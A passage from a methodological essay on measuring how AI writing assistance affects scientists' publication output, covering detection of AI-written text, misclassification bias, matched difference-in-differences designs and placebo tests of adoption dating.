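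Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show which co-author used AI. If one of five authors used it to polish the abstract and a researcher labels all five as users, four of the labels may be wrong. The detector would also miss AI help with coding, which often comes from the same chatbots. Of the scientists in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) who named a tool they used for programming, 78% named a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and 14% named a dedicated coding tool.

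### Disclosures, surveys and usage logs

Most journals now ask authors to declare AI use, but very few authors do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because it divides an estimated share of text by a share of papers.

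Mandatory questions at submission work better. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) cites figures from the American Association for Cancer Research, which requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. Fewer than a quarter did so in 2024. An author who discloses AI use is probably telling the truth, so disclosures produce few false positives. But a comparison group of everyone who disclosed nothing would include many AI users.

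Surveys produce higher figures, though these vary heavily with the question. In a spring 2024 *Nature* survey cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used AI to edit a paper and 8% had used it to write a first draft. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, cites recent surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers used AI somewhere in their research. Surveys can also cover the use of AI for coding and ideas, but people may under-report their use, and anonymous responses can't be matched to anyone's publications.

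Usage logs would solve several of these problems, since they record when someone used a chatbot and for what. Bao and colleagues say the lack of such data is the main limitation of their study. A researcher would still have to match each account to its owner's publications, with the owner's consent. One company's logs also don't cover its competitors' models, or show whether the scientist kept any of the chatbot's text.

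### How far AI-assisted writing has spread

The newest estimates suggest that AI-assisted writing is now normal in biomedicine. Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1.19 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, a US government archive, and estimated the share with signs of AI assistance anywhere in the main text:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
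| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |

Earlier studies that used only the gap in word frequencies put the 2024 figure at 12% to 16%. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate for AI assistance was 68% in the discussion section and 32% in the methods.

Doctoral dissertations show a lower rate. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran Pangram on the abstracts of about 226,000 science and engineering dissertations from US universities. They found AI writing in none of those filed before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed AI use.

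The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because Pangram mainly detects AI-generated text, while marker words also pick up AI editing. Holzwarth and colleagues' 2025 estimate also varies by country. It is 39% for papers whose first author worked in the United States, 82% for China and 85% for South Korea. So there is no single rate of AI use, and a study's comparison group may contain few AI users under one definition and many under another.

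A dissertation has only one author, so there is no doubt about who used the tool. Gross and colleagues could therefore compare users with non-users from the same programme and year, and found that users were less likely to go into academic research. Either relying on AI changed their prospects, or students already planning to leave academia put less effort into the writing. If the second explanation is right, users and non-users would have published at different rates even without AI.

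### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Suppose a share a of the scientists labelled as users really use AI, and so does a share b of those labelled as non-users. Without AI, both groups would have gained g papers a year, and AI adds E papers for anyone who uses it. Then

Change among labelled users = g + a × E

Change among labelled non-users = g + b × E

Estimate = (a − b) × E

If AI really adds one paper a year and 90% of the labelled users are real users, the estimate depends on how many users are hidden in the comparison group:

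| Labelled users who use AI (a) | Labelled non-users who use AI (b) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 papers |
| 90% | 50% | 0.4 papers |
| 90% | 80% | 0.1 papers |
| 90% | 90% | 0 papers |

In the last row the labels carry no information, and the study finds nothing even though AI helped nearly everyone.

The biomedical figures give a rough idea of how high b could be, though they count papers rather than scientists. In 2025, 77% of papers had signs of AI assistance in the main text but only 53% had them in the abstract, so at least 24 in every 100 used AI only in the main text. A researcher who read only abstracts, even with a flawless detector, would put those 24 among the 47 classed as non-users. That would make b at least 51% and the estimate at most about half the true effect. With the December 2025 figures, b would be at least 66% and the estimate at most about a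 third of the true effect.

A detector that misses edited text does worse. If 89% of scientists used AI and the detector correctly flagged 30%, then 59 of every 70 unflagged scientists would be users. That makes b 84%, and the estimate would be 16% of the true effect. A researcher who knew a and b could correct for this by multiplying the estimate by about six, but if b were five points higher, the multiplier would need to be about nine. Correction becomes impossible as AI use approaches 100%, because almost no non-users are left to compare with.

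The arithmetic differs slightly for percentage effects. If both groups start with the same output and AI raises each user's output by a proportion E, the ratio of their outputs afterwards is (1 + aE) ÷ (1 + bE), which can't exceed a ÷ b however large E is. Filimonovic and colleagues reported a 72% rise. Even if every labelled user really used AI, the true effect would have to be 87% to produce that rise if a tenth of the comparison group used it too, 149% if three-tenths did and 514% if half did. If more than 58% did, no effect would be large enough. So if AI use was common in the comparison group by 2025, either the labelled users gained much more from AI than the hidden users in the comparison group, or part of the 72% isn't an effect of AI.

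Dilution may have hidden a larger change in journal rank. If a − b were one third, an estimate of 1% would mean a true effect of about 3%, which is still small.

All this assumes that AI helps hidden users as much as labelled ones. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, show what happens when it doesn't:

Estimate = a × (effect on correctly labelled users) − b × (effect on hidden users)

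Suppose scientists who paste in AI text are easy to detect and gain half a paper a year, while those who edit carefully escape detection and gain a whole paper. If a is 80% and b is 50%, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. AI appears to reduce output, even though it helped everyone who used it. Denteh and Kédagni criticise applied researchers who assume that wrong labels can only move an estimate toward zero. That assumption holds if the errors are unrelated to people's outcomes and the labels are better than chance.

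Wrong labels can also violate the parallel-trends assumption. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) shows that the assumption can hold for real users and real non-users but fail for the labelled groups. For instance, a detector might wrongly flag scientists who pay for copy-editing. If those scientists also have growing grant funding, the labelled users' output would have grown faster than the comparison group's even without AI.

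### Comparing groups instead of individuals

Some researchers compare groups that probably took up AI at different rates, such as men and women or native and non-native English speakers, instead of labelling individuals. Group membership doesn't depend on a scientist's recent papers, so this removes the bias that arises when prolific scientists have more chances to be flagged. The estimate is still (a − b) × E, but a and b are now the rates of AI use in the two groups.

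Tang and colleagues (2025) compared men and women who post preprints on SSRN, and found that men's output rose by 6.4% more than women's after ChatGPT's release. Filimonovic and colleagues estimate that by 2025 output had risen by roughly 72% for both men and women labelled as AI users. Both results could be right if a larger share of men used AI. If each user gained 72%, a gap in use of about ten percentage points would produce the 6.4% difference. The survey of scientists who program provides some evidence of such a gap. Women in it reported using AI less often than men did, although the overall test for gender differences was not statistically significant.

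Comparing men and women can show whether the gap in their output widened after ChatGPT's release, but estimating how much AI helps a person who uses it also requires data on use by gender. Anything else that affected men and women differently after 2022, such as the recovery from pandemic school closures, would also look like an effect of AI. If AI had doubled everyone's output, the percentage gap would not have changed.

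Grouping scientists by language separates AI users from non-users more clearly. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that scientists used AI to help write 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from the rest of the world. Because these shares differ by 35 points, a comparison between the two groups would capture about a third of AI's effect, or more if AI helps non-native speakers more.

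Several studies compare these groups, but most measure writing style. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) uses native English speakers as the comparison group for everyone else. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) infers over a million authors' native language from the origins of their names, and finds that the range of vocabulary in native and non-native speakers' abstracts became more similar after ChatGPT. That is good evidence that non-native speakers' writing changed more, but it doesn't show that they published more. Names are also an imperfect guide to native language, since someone with a Chinese surname may have grown up speaking English.

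*Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) does look at output, using a triple difference. It takes the change in poorer countries' publications relative to richer countries' in fields that depend heavily on prose, such as marketing, and subtracts the same relative change in fields that depend less on prose, such as geometry. This removes anything that affected a country's research equally in all fields. The estimated effects on the number of articles were small and varied with the choice of years. Poorer countries' share of first authors in the prose-heavy fields rose by 3.7 percentage points in 2023 and 2.9 in 2024, relative to the other fields. The better-established of the poorer countries appeared to have an advantage, but it disappeared after adjusting for trends that began before ChatGPT. The study concludes that it did not identify a causal effect, which seems right, since marketing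 and geometry may have developed differently for many reasons.

Legal access to ChatGPT doesn't reliably show which scientists used AI. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and a study could use scientists there as a comparison group because they didn't individually choose the restriction. However, they could get around it by buying foreign accounts or connecting through proxy servers. Bao and colleagues estimate that in August 2023, before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public, AI had assisted 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. If a study treated China as the group without AI, AI use would be 11 percentage points lower in its supposed AI group than in its comparison group, so a real benefit from AI would look like a loss.

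Bao and colleagues also compared restricted countries only with other Asian countries where English is not an official language, and AI use was still no lower in the restricted countries. Italy's ban lasted only four weeks in spring 2023, too short to have much effect on annual publication counts. Journals with an AI policy can't serve as a comparison group either, because He and Bu found that AI text spread just as fast in them as in journals without one.

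## A matched study of social scientists and its parallel-trends assumption

Comparing countries or genders avoids labeling individuals, but it captures only part of AI's effect. Filimonovic and colleagues instead label each scientist as a user or a non-user, then pair users with non-users who had the same publication record before ChatGPT. Their estimate of a 72% rise in output is right only if the users, without AI, would have published as much on average as the matched non-users did.

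### Data and design

The October 2026 revision uses Scopus, a large database of academic publications. It covers peer-reviewed journal articles in English from 2019 to 2025, in economics, psychology and the other social sciences, including sociology, law and geography. Each author has a paper count for each of the seven years, with a zero for years in which they published nothing.

Filimonovic and colleagues began with 65 candidate marker words from earlier research and kept the 12 whose frequency in their data rose by at least 200% between 2021 and 2025. For each author, they calculated the share of marker words in titles and abstracts. They counted an author as an AI user if that share was higher in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022, however small the increase. Because the rule compares authors with their own past, always having used a marker word often doesn't by itself make someone a user.

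They then paired each user with one non-user by propensity-score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person belongs to the treated group, here the AI users, based on prior characteristics. These included each author's paper count and average journal rank in every year from 2019 to 2022, as well as field, gender, career age, collaboration habits and how different the main language of the author's country is from English. Two authors could form a pair only if both their scores and their yearly records were close. This left 107,418 authors.

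Matching also changed which users the study describes. The labelled users averaged 1.21 papers in 2022, but those who remained after matching averaged 0.64. Many of the most productive users evidently had no suitable match, so the results mostly concern people who publish less than one article a year.

The study dates everyone's adoption to the release of ChatGPT and uses 2022 as the baseline year, so it avoids the problems of staggered adoption. But someone who first used a chatbot in 2025 counts as a user from 2023. Suppose AI raises a scientist's output by 72% as soon as they start using it, and that 25% of the labelled users had started by 2023, 58% by 2024 and all of them by 2025. The estimated effect would be 18% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, even though the benefit to each user never changed.

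### The rise in output

The actual estimates, from a Poisson event study, are close to those figures. Relative to the comparison group, users' output was about 19% higher in 2023, 42% higher in 2024 and 72% higher in 2025. Because the study includes so many authors, the 95% confidence interval for 2025 is narrow, from roughly 68% to 75%. The 2025 estimate varies more with the choice of labels and sample, from 52% to 88%.

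The gain is modest in absolute terms. Matched users averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, and 72% of that is 0.46 papers a year, or about one extra article every two years. This estimate is rough because the 72% is relative to what users would have published in 2025 without AI, which may not have been 0.64 papers.

The gains differ between groups of scientists:

| Group | Estimated rise in output, 2025 |
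|---|---|
| Native English-speaking countries | 57% |
| Countries linguistically distant from English | 97% |
| Early-career researchers | 82% |
| Senior researchers | 64% |
| Writing-intensive subfields | 62% |
| Coding-intensive subfields | 97% |

The language difference is what one would expect if AI makes it easier to write in English. The difference by career stage may have the same cause, since younger researchers have less practice at writing papers, though Filimonovic and colleagues note that they may also be quicker to adopt new digital tools. The last two rows fit the writing explanation less well. If help with prose were the main source of the gains, the gains should be larger in history or law than in computational work. Perhaps the coders also got help with their code, but the contrast is tentative because only 2,122 authors were in the coding-intensive group.

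### How the study changed between versions

The first version, from October 2025, used a smaller sample and different methods.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2021–2024 | 2019–2025 |
| Authors | 32,480 | 107,418 |
| Matched users' average papers in 2021 | 2.87 | 0.67 |
| Output used for matching | 2021 and 2022 | 2019 to 2022 |
| Non-users per user | 3 | 1 |
| Model of output | log(Y + 1) | Poisson |
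| Estimate for 2023 | 15% | 19% |
| Estimate for 2024 | 36% | 42% |
| Estimate for 2025 | none | 72% |

The revision's estimate for 2024 is six points higher than the first version's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Everyone in the first sample had published at least one paper in each of 2021 and 2022, whereas the second includes many people who published nothing in some years. The first version's percentages also came from log(Y + 1), which, as Chen and Roth showed, doesn't give a percentage change in papers. The coefficient for 2024 was 0.361, which the first version reported as 36%. For a scientist who publishes three papers a year, that increase in log(Y + 1) means publishing about 4.7, a rise of 58%. The revision avoids this problem by using a Poisson model.

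The revision is more cautious about output, as it is about "quality". The first version concluded that AI adoption "leads to significant increases in individual research productivity". The revision mostly says AI-assisted writing is "associated with" higher output, though it still calls its estimates effects in many places.

Filimonovic and colleagues also changed their view of whether their estimate was likely to be too low or too high. In ProMarket in January 2026, they argued that their method missed many AI users and that the true effects were "probably even stronger". By October, they warned that the estimate could be too high, because researchers who publish more also produce more text in which marker words can be found.

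### Why the pre-trends are flat

The event study shows almost no difference in trend between users and non-users before ChatGPT. Normally this would be some support for parallel trends. Here it mostly reflects how the researchers chose the comparison group, as the averages before and after matching make clear:

| Papers per author | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
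| All non-users | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Users' lead | 26% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Matched users | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Matched non-users | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

In the unmatched sample, future AI users were already diverging from everyone else. After matching, the two groups' averages agree to three decimal places in all four years, and in the simplest regression the estimated differences for 2019, 2020 and 2021 are all 0.0000. The matching procedure guarantees this agreement, so it can't show whether the groups would have stayed together after 2022 without AI.

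Matching also makes the earlier gap between the groups zero, so there is nothing to subtract from the later gap. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, point out that matching on earlier outcomes removes the second difference. The study therefore compares later output between people with similar pasts. In the simplest regression, the estimate for 2025 is 79%, which just means that users published 1.79 times as many papers that year as their matched counterparts.

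The study therefore relies on a different assumption from ordinary parallel trends. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021) describes it as independence between treatment and potential outcomes, given past outcomes. Here, it means that if two scientists had the same record up to 2022 and otherwise looked alike, knowing which of them took up AI would not help predict how much each would have published without it.

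Regression to the mean is one reason to doubt this. Suppose future users typically publish 1.2 papers a year and non-users 0.8, and a researcher matches a user and a non-user who both averaged one. The user has probably published less than usual during those years, and the non-user more. Afterwards both will tend to return towards their usual rates, and a gap will open between them even if AI has no effect.

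Ham and Miratrix work out the size of this error in a simple linear model. Let r be the reliability of past output, meaning the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people and not luck. Then

Error without matching = later gap without AI − earlier gap

Error with matching = (1 − r) × later gap without AI

Both gaps are those between all users and all non-users, before any matching. If the earlier gap is 0.4 papers and r is 0.8, the errors are:

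| Later gap without AI | Error without matching | Error with matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

In the first row, parallel trends holds, and matching biases an estimate that would otherwise have been correct. In the other rows, users' lead would have grown even without AI, and matching removes only some of the error.

Since the users' lead was growing before 2022, matching may well have been the better choice for this study. Ham and Miratrix reached a similar conclusion about a study of Missouri schools that had lost their principals. Test scores in those schools were already falling, and matching on past scores probably made the estimate more credible. They also show that matching on several years of outcomes raises reliability, and the revised study uses four years. Matching would work even better if scientists turned to AI because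 of a bad year, since a non-user with an equally bad year would be just as likely to recover. Ham and Miratrix's model leaves that case out.

The timing of the gains limits how much regression to the mean can explain. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, the full return to normal happens in 2023 and the effect doesn't grow afterward. Regression to the mean could then explain at most the 19% gain estimated for that year, assuming AI did not reduce anyone's output. The rise to 72% would still need another explanation, either AI or some difference between the groups that develops more slowly.

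A flat pre-trend doesn't show whether matching has worked. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) tested the two methods together in simulations based on Oregon Medicaid claims. A parallel-trends test on the matched sample did not reliably distinguish cases where matching had worked from cases where it had failed. The bias was usually larger when outcomes fluctuated more from year to year, because it is hard to separate temporary fluctuations from real trends when matching. Yearly paper counts fluctuate a lot, especially among people who average less than one paper a year. The article recommends reporting unmatched estimates alongside matched ones. The first version of the social scientists study included an unmatched chart, but every robustness check in the revision uses a matched sample.

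### What past output may not reveal

Two scientists with identical records can have very different prospects. If one has three manuscripts under review at the end of 2022 and the other has none, the first will publish more over the next two years with or without AI. The first will also be writing and revising more abstracts, which gives them more reason to try a chatbot.

The 2023 estimate suggests that such pipelines matter. If ChatGPT appeared too late to affect whether 70% of 2023's articles came out that year, AI would have had to increase the other 30% by 63% to raise total output by 19%. That is possible, since a chatbot can speed up a final round of revisions, but it would be a surprisingly large effect for a new tool in its first year. The 2023 rise was also larger in economics (31%) than in the other social sciences excluding psychology (15%). A large early effect in economics is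 unexpected because its journals are known for slow review.

Ambition could work the same way. A postdoctoral researcher who needs a permanent job by 2025 has a strong incentive to publish more and to try anything that might help. Past output is a poor guide to that incentive, particularly for people who have just begun to publish. This could explain part of the larger estimate for early-career researchers, even if AI helps them no more than it helps senior researchers.

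Funding is another possible cause. Zeldow and Hatfield show that a difference between groups can bias the estimate if the difference or its effect on the outcome changes over time. A user who wins a large grant in 2023 and hires two assistants will publish more than a counterpart who doesn't, and the estimated effect of AI would include the extra papers. Grants and universities are not among the characteristics that the study compares before and after matching. Those characteristics include how distant a country's language is from English but not the country itself, so a user and their counterpart could have quite different incentives to publish.

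Social scientists who try ChatGPT early may also be quick to adopt online survey platforms, new datasets or better statistical software, each of which could raise their output without a language model.

These differences would all make the estimate too high, but others could make it too low. A scientist who has just lost a co-author who did the writing might turn to AI and still publish less than before. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that funding, institutional support, research pipelines and motivation could affect their results. Matching and author fixed effects cannot remove a difference that appears only after 2022.

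Rambachan and Roth's bounds don't help much here, because they depend on earlier changes in the gap, which matching has reduced almost to zero. The unmatched averages are a better guide to how much the gap might have grown without AI. They show the ratio of users' output to non-users' rising by about 20% between 2019 and 2022. If this ratio had risen by the same proportion again by 2025 without AI, the estimate from the simplest regression would fall from 79% to 48% (1.785 ÷ 1.205 = 1.48). If it had grown by about 10% a year, as it did from 2019 to 2020, the estimate would be 33%. It would have had to grow by 21% a year to explain the full 79%.

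This adjustment is probably too harsh, because matching should have removed part of the tendency to pull ahead. It makes it unlikely that earlier trends explain the entire rise, though they could explain a substantial part. It does not account for errors in the labels, or for differences that first appeared after 2022 and were larger than any earlier ones.

### Excluded authors and the controls

Another problem is that the study uses information from after ChatGPT's release to decide whom to include. The labelling rule requires text from both periods, so it leaves out newcomers and people who stopped publishing after 2022. The matched sample also excludes anyone who started publishing less than three years before the 2022 baseline. This leaves out doctoral students who wrote their first papers in 2021, who may be among the people AI helps most.

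Excluding people who stopped publishing can hide an effect. Suppose 100 AI users and 100 non-users are alike, and that without AI, half of each group would publish two papers after 2022 and the other half none. AI adds one paper for every user. All 100 users now have at least one paper, so they stay in the study and average two. Only the 50 non-users with two papers stay, so their average is also two. The estimated effect is zero, although AI gave every user an extra paper. In this respect, the 72% could be too low.

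The main regression also controls for the author's number of distinct co-authors and whether they published a solo paper, both measured in the same year as the outcome. These controls are meant to avoid mistaking a change in collaboration for an effect of AI-assisted writing. But a scientist who publishes nothing in a given year can't have published a solo paper, so the solo-paper control partly measures output itself. In the regression, years with a solo paper have almost three times the output of years without one, other things equal.

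AI may also change both controls. Filimonovic and colleagues estimate that by 2025 AI users had 17% more co-authors and 36% more solo papers than they would have had without it. If AI lets someone finish a paper alone, that paper is part of AI's effect, so holding solo work constant removes some of the effect from the estimate.

Zeldow and Hatfield explain that when the treatment changes a variable that also affects the outcome, a regression can be biased with or without a control for that variable. Controlling for it may remove the part of the effect that works through it. Leaving it out may violate parallel trends, if the variable would have changed differently in the two groups even without the treatment. Here the choice makes little difference, since dropping both controls raises the 2025 estimate from 72% to 79%. The 79% is easier to interpret.

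### What the robustness checks answer

Filimonovic and colleagues reran the analysis with different labels and comparison groups, matching the authors again each time.

| Change to the study | Estimate for 2023 | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 19% | 72% |
| Label authors from solo papers only | 25% | 52% |
| Also require more varied vocabulary | 12% | 68% |
| Give later papers more weight in the label | 20% | 73–75% |
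| Keep markers that grew by 100% or more | 13% | 59% |
| Keep markers that grew by 300% or more | 20% | 85% |
| Drop the 5% of users with the smallest increase in markers | 15% | 66% |
| Drop the 10% with the smallest increase | 10% | 59% |
| Drop comparison authors linked to users before ChatGPT | 20% | 81% |
| Drop comparison authors linked to users at any time | 25% | 88% |
| Remove the limits on differences in yearly records | 19% | 62% |

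The first check looks for AI use only in solo papers, where a change in vocabulary is much more likely to be the scientist's own, because co-authored abstracts don't show which author used AI. The estimate drops to 52%, but the drop may be partly chance, since only about 3,000 authors had solo papers in both periods and the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 72%. The check makes it unlikely that the whole result comes from misattributing co-authors' prose. It doesn't address whether AI users would have published more anyway, and requiring a solo paper after 2022 again selects people by their later output.

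The vocabulary check tests whether the labelled authors changed how they write in general or just used a few fashionable words. It measures lexical diversity by how long a text can run before repetition pushes the proportion of distinct words below 72%. The two groups' abstracts were about equally diverse before ChatGPT, but by 2025 the users' abstracts had become about 10% more diverse relative to the comparison group's. This is fairly good evidence that the labels pick up a real change in writing. When a label required both more marker words and more varied vocabulary, the estimated rise in output was 68%, close to the original estimate. But the check doesn't rule out other causes of that rise, such as a scientist winning a large grant in the same year they start writing with AI.

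Giving later papers more weight addresses the delay in publication. An article from 2023 may contain a marker word even though its authors finished it before ChatGPT existed, and they could then be mislabeled as AI users. The estimates barely change when papers from 2025 count up to nine times as much as those from 2023. This supports the labels, but it can't show when work on the extra papers began.

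The results for the marker words are less consistent. A stricter word list gives a larger effect, as expected if it mislabels fewer non-users as users. Dropping the authors with the smallest increases in marker words should also raise the estimate, since their labels are the least certain, but the estimate falls from 72% to 59%. This may be partly because of how paper counts affect the labels. Filimonovic and colleagues present these as sensitivity tests, not as tests of whether heavier use brings larger gains, which is sensible because the two results point in opposite directions.

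Spillovers between co-authors would make AI's effect look smaller, and removing linked authors addresses this. Removing comparison authors who had worked with a future AI user before ChatGPT raises the estimate to 81%, as expected if there were spillovers. Removing anyone who worked with a user at any time up to 2025 raises it to 88%.

The second figure is less reliable. Comparison authors who published a lot after 2022 had more co-authors, so they were more likely to have worked with a user and be dropped from the sample. Those who remained would have published less on average even without spillovers. Filimonovic and colleagues recognise that authors without links are probably less well connected, and they don't treat the increase as a measure of spillovers. The 81% estimate doesn't depend on selecting people by what they did after ChatGPT's release, although it too may compare users with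 less connected scientists.

The last check comes closest to addressing the parallel-trends problem. The main analysis requires each pair of authors to have similar output and journal rank in every year before ChatGPT. The check drops that requirement and matches authors on the propensity score alone, and the estimate falls to 62%. The sample also grows to about 148,000 authors, so the lower estimate may reflect the added authors as well as the looser matching. A more demanding test would match authors on their output in 2019 and 2020 only, then see whether the pairs still had similar output in 2021 and 2022. Any gap that opened in those two years could not be an effect of ChatGPT.

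## When AI use is inferred from the papers being counted

Filimonovic and colleagues identify AI users from the same papers they count as output. A scientist who publishes ten papers gives the detector ten times as many chances to find signs of AI as a scientist who publishes one. High output can therefore make someone count as an AI user even if AI didn't increase their output, and matching can't solve this problem.

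Economists have examined this problem most closely in a study of preprints that uses the papers to infer whether and when each author adopted AI.

### Dating adoption by the first flagged paper

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, all posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly for other reasons, and kept only authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. They then counted each author's monthly preprints from January 2022 to June 2024.

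To find AI users, Kusumegi and colleagues ran a mixture model on each abstract, using GPT-3.5's rewrites of older abstracts as the sample of AI text. They flagged an abstract if the model estimated that AI had altered more than 10% of its sentences. An author's adoption date is the month of their first flagged abstract, and they count as a user from then on. Authors with no flagged abstract by June 2024 form the comparison group. Because these authors have no adoption date, the researchers gave each of them a random one between January 2023 and June 2024.

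Users' output rose relative to the comparison group's in all three archives:

| Archive | Published rise | Rise if the published figure is a Poisson coefficient | Extra preprints a year (linear model) | Average preprints in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 44% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 70% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 82% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The published percentages appear to be Poisson coefficients multiplied by 100, since the supplement lists the coefficients as 0.362, 0.529 and 0.598. If so, the true percentage increases are the larger figures in the third column.

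The rise in output persisted across many robustness checks. Kusumegi and colleagues tried other detectors, tested introductions instead of abstracts, counted only first and last authors as users, and split the credit for each paper among its co-authors. The estimated effect was positive in 138 of 148 arXiv fields. But all these checks dated adoption the same way, so none could show whether the dating method itself produced the rise.

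In their self-posted version of the article, Kusumegi and colleagues write that they "do not provide causal identification" and warn that an author's apparent adoption date may depend on how much that author produces.

### How a rise can appear without an effect

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that dating adoption by the first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if AI does nothing. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, regardless of what it flags elsewhere. In a month when an author posts n papers,

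Chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged as AI-assisted, the chance of at least one flagged paper in a month is zero with no papers, 20% with one, 36% with two and 67% with five. The month in which a scientist is recorded as adopting AI therefore tends to be one with more papers than usual. Kusumegi and colleagues recognised this and left that month out of their estimates. Renault and colleagues put it back, using the original data and code, and found a sharp jump in output.

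Leaving out the adoption month doesn't solve the problem, because the months before it are unusual too. They can't contain a flagged paper, or adoption would have been dated earlier. A month with many papers would probably have contained one, so the months before adoption tend to have fewer papers than usual.

Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, at random times. With p at 20%, that average consists of 0.2 flagged papers and 0.8 unflagged ones. In months with no flagged papers, the author therefore averages 0.8 papers. After the first flag, there is no such restriction, and the average returns to 1. Output appears to have risen by 25%, although the author's behaviour never changed. In general,

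Output after ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

Spurious Poisson coefficient = −log(1 − p)

For p = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.223, which corresponds to the 25% rise. For p = 0.3, the spurious rise is 43%.

The comparison group doesn't cancel this out. Its members have no flagged papers at all, so all their months after ChatGPT's release are quiet ones:

| Papers per month, with no effect of AI | 2022 | From 2023 until adoption date | After adoption date |
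|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged authors | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Never-flagged authors (random date) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two groups have the same output until the adoption date, then diverge. On an event-study chart, this would look like flat pre-trends followed by a clear effect.

A perfect detector would not fix the problem. If scientists used AI for a random fifth of their papers, the detector would flag those papers, and the spurious rise would still be 25%.

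The bias is larger when papers arrive in bursts. In an extreme case, an author posts four papers in a quarter of all months and none in the rest, which still averages one a month. A four-paper month has a 59% chance of containing a flag, so months without a flag average only 0.48 papers. Output would appear to more than double after the first flag.

The same mechanism could also distort comparisons between groups of scientists. Using bioRxiv data, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. They suggest that AI most helps scientists who find it hardest to write in English. That is plausible, but they also use AI for more of their papers. If the detector flagged 30% of one group's papers and 10% of the other's, the spurious rises would be 43%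 and 11%, even if AI increased neither group's output.

### Simulated authors and placebo flags

Renault and colleagues checked the argument by simulating 100,000 authors over 30 months. Each author's output varied randomly around a fixed average, and AI had no effect on it. From month 11, every paper had the same chance of being flagged. Renault and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times and analysed it with the same kind of regression as the original study. For the months after adoption, the regression found a statistically significant positive effect in 99.8% of cases. When they assigned adoption dates at random instead, the figure was 4.9%, about the rate expected from a test at the 5% level.

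The estimators that economists developed for staggered adoption don't help. They change the comparison group for adopters but take the adoption dates as given, and here those dates depend on output. Kusumegi and colleagues already used one of these estimators, stacking, and Renault and colleagues got similar results with others.

Simulated authors may not behave like real ones, so Renault and colleagues also rebuilt the arXiv study from public records. They trained their own version of the detector and obtained an average coefficient of 0.36 over the 17 months after adoption, close to the published result. They then ran three placebo tests, which keep the dating rule but replace the signal of AI use with something uninformative:

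| What triggers "adoption" | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| The AI detector (replication) | 0.36 |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 0.37 |
| A random flag on 10%, 20% or 30% of papers | 0.30 |
| The AI detector, applied to 2020–2022 | 0.11 |

An author's first use of the word "data" after December 2022 can't show when they started using ChatGPT, but treating it as the start date produces as large a rise in output as using the detector does. Part of the published estimate must therefore come from the rule for dating adoption. Flagging papers at random confirms that the bias grows with the share flagged. The coefficient is 0.16 when 10% of papers are flagged, 0.31 at 20% and 0.44 at 30%.

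In the original study, Kusumegi and colleagues raised the threshold for flagging an abstract as AI-assisted from 10% of its sentences to 50%, and the arXiv coefficient fell from 0.362 to 0.201. They argued that the higher threshold misses lightly edited papers and so puts some AI users in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues point out that the higher threshold also flags fewer papers, which could explain the drop because it reduces the bias from inferring AI use from the papers being counted.

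One of the original checks is consistent with the first explanation, but it would also bring back the timing bias. Kusumegi and colleagues kept the strict threshold but removed authors whose adoption status or date was unclear because of papers scoring between 10% and 50%. The arXiv coefficient rose back to 0.375. However, the remaining users could have no paper above 10% before adoption, so their output in those earlier months would be as low as it was in the main analysis.

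### What a matching placebo can prove

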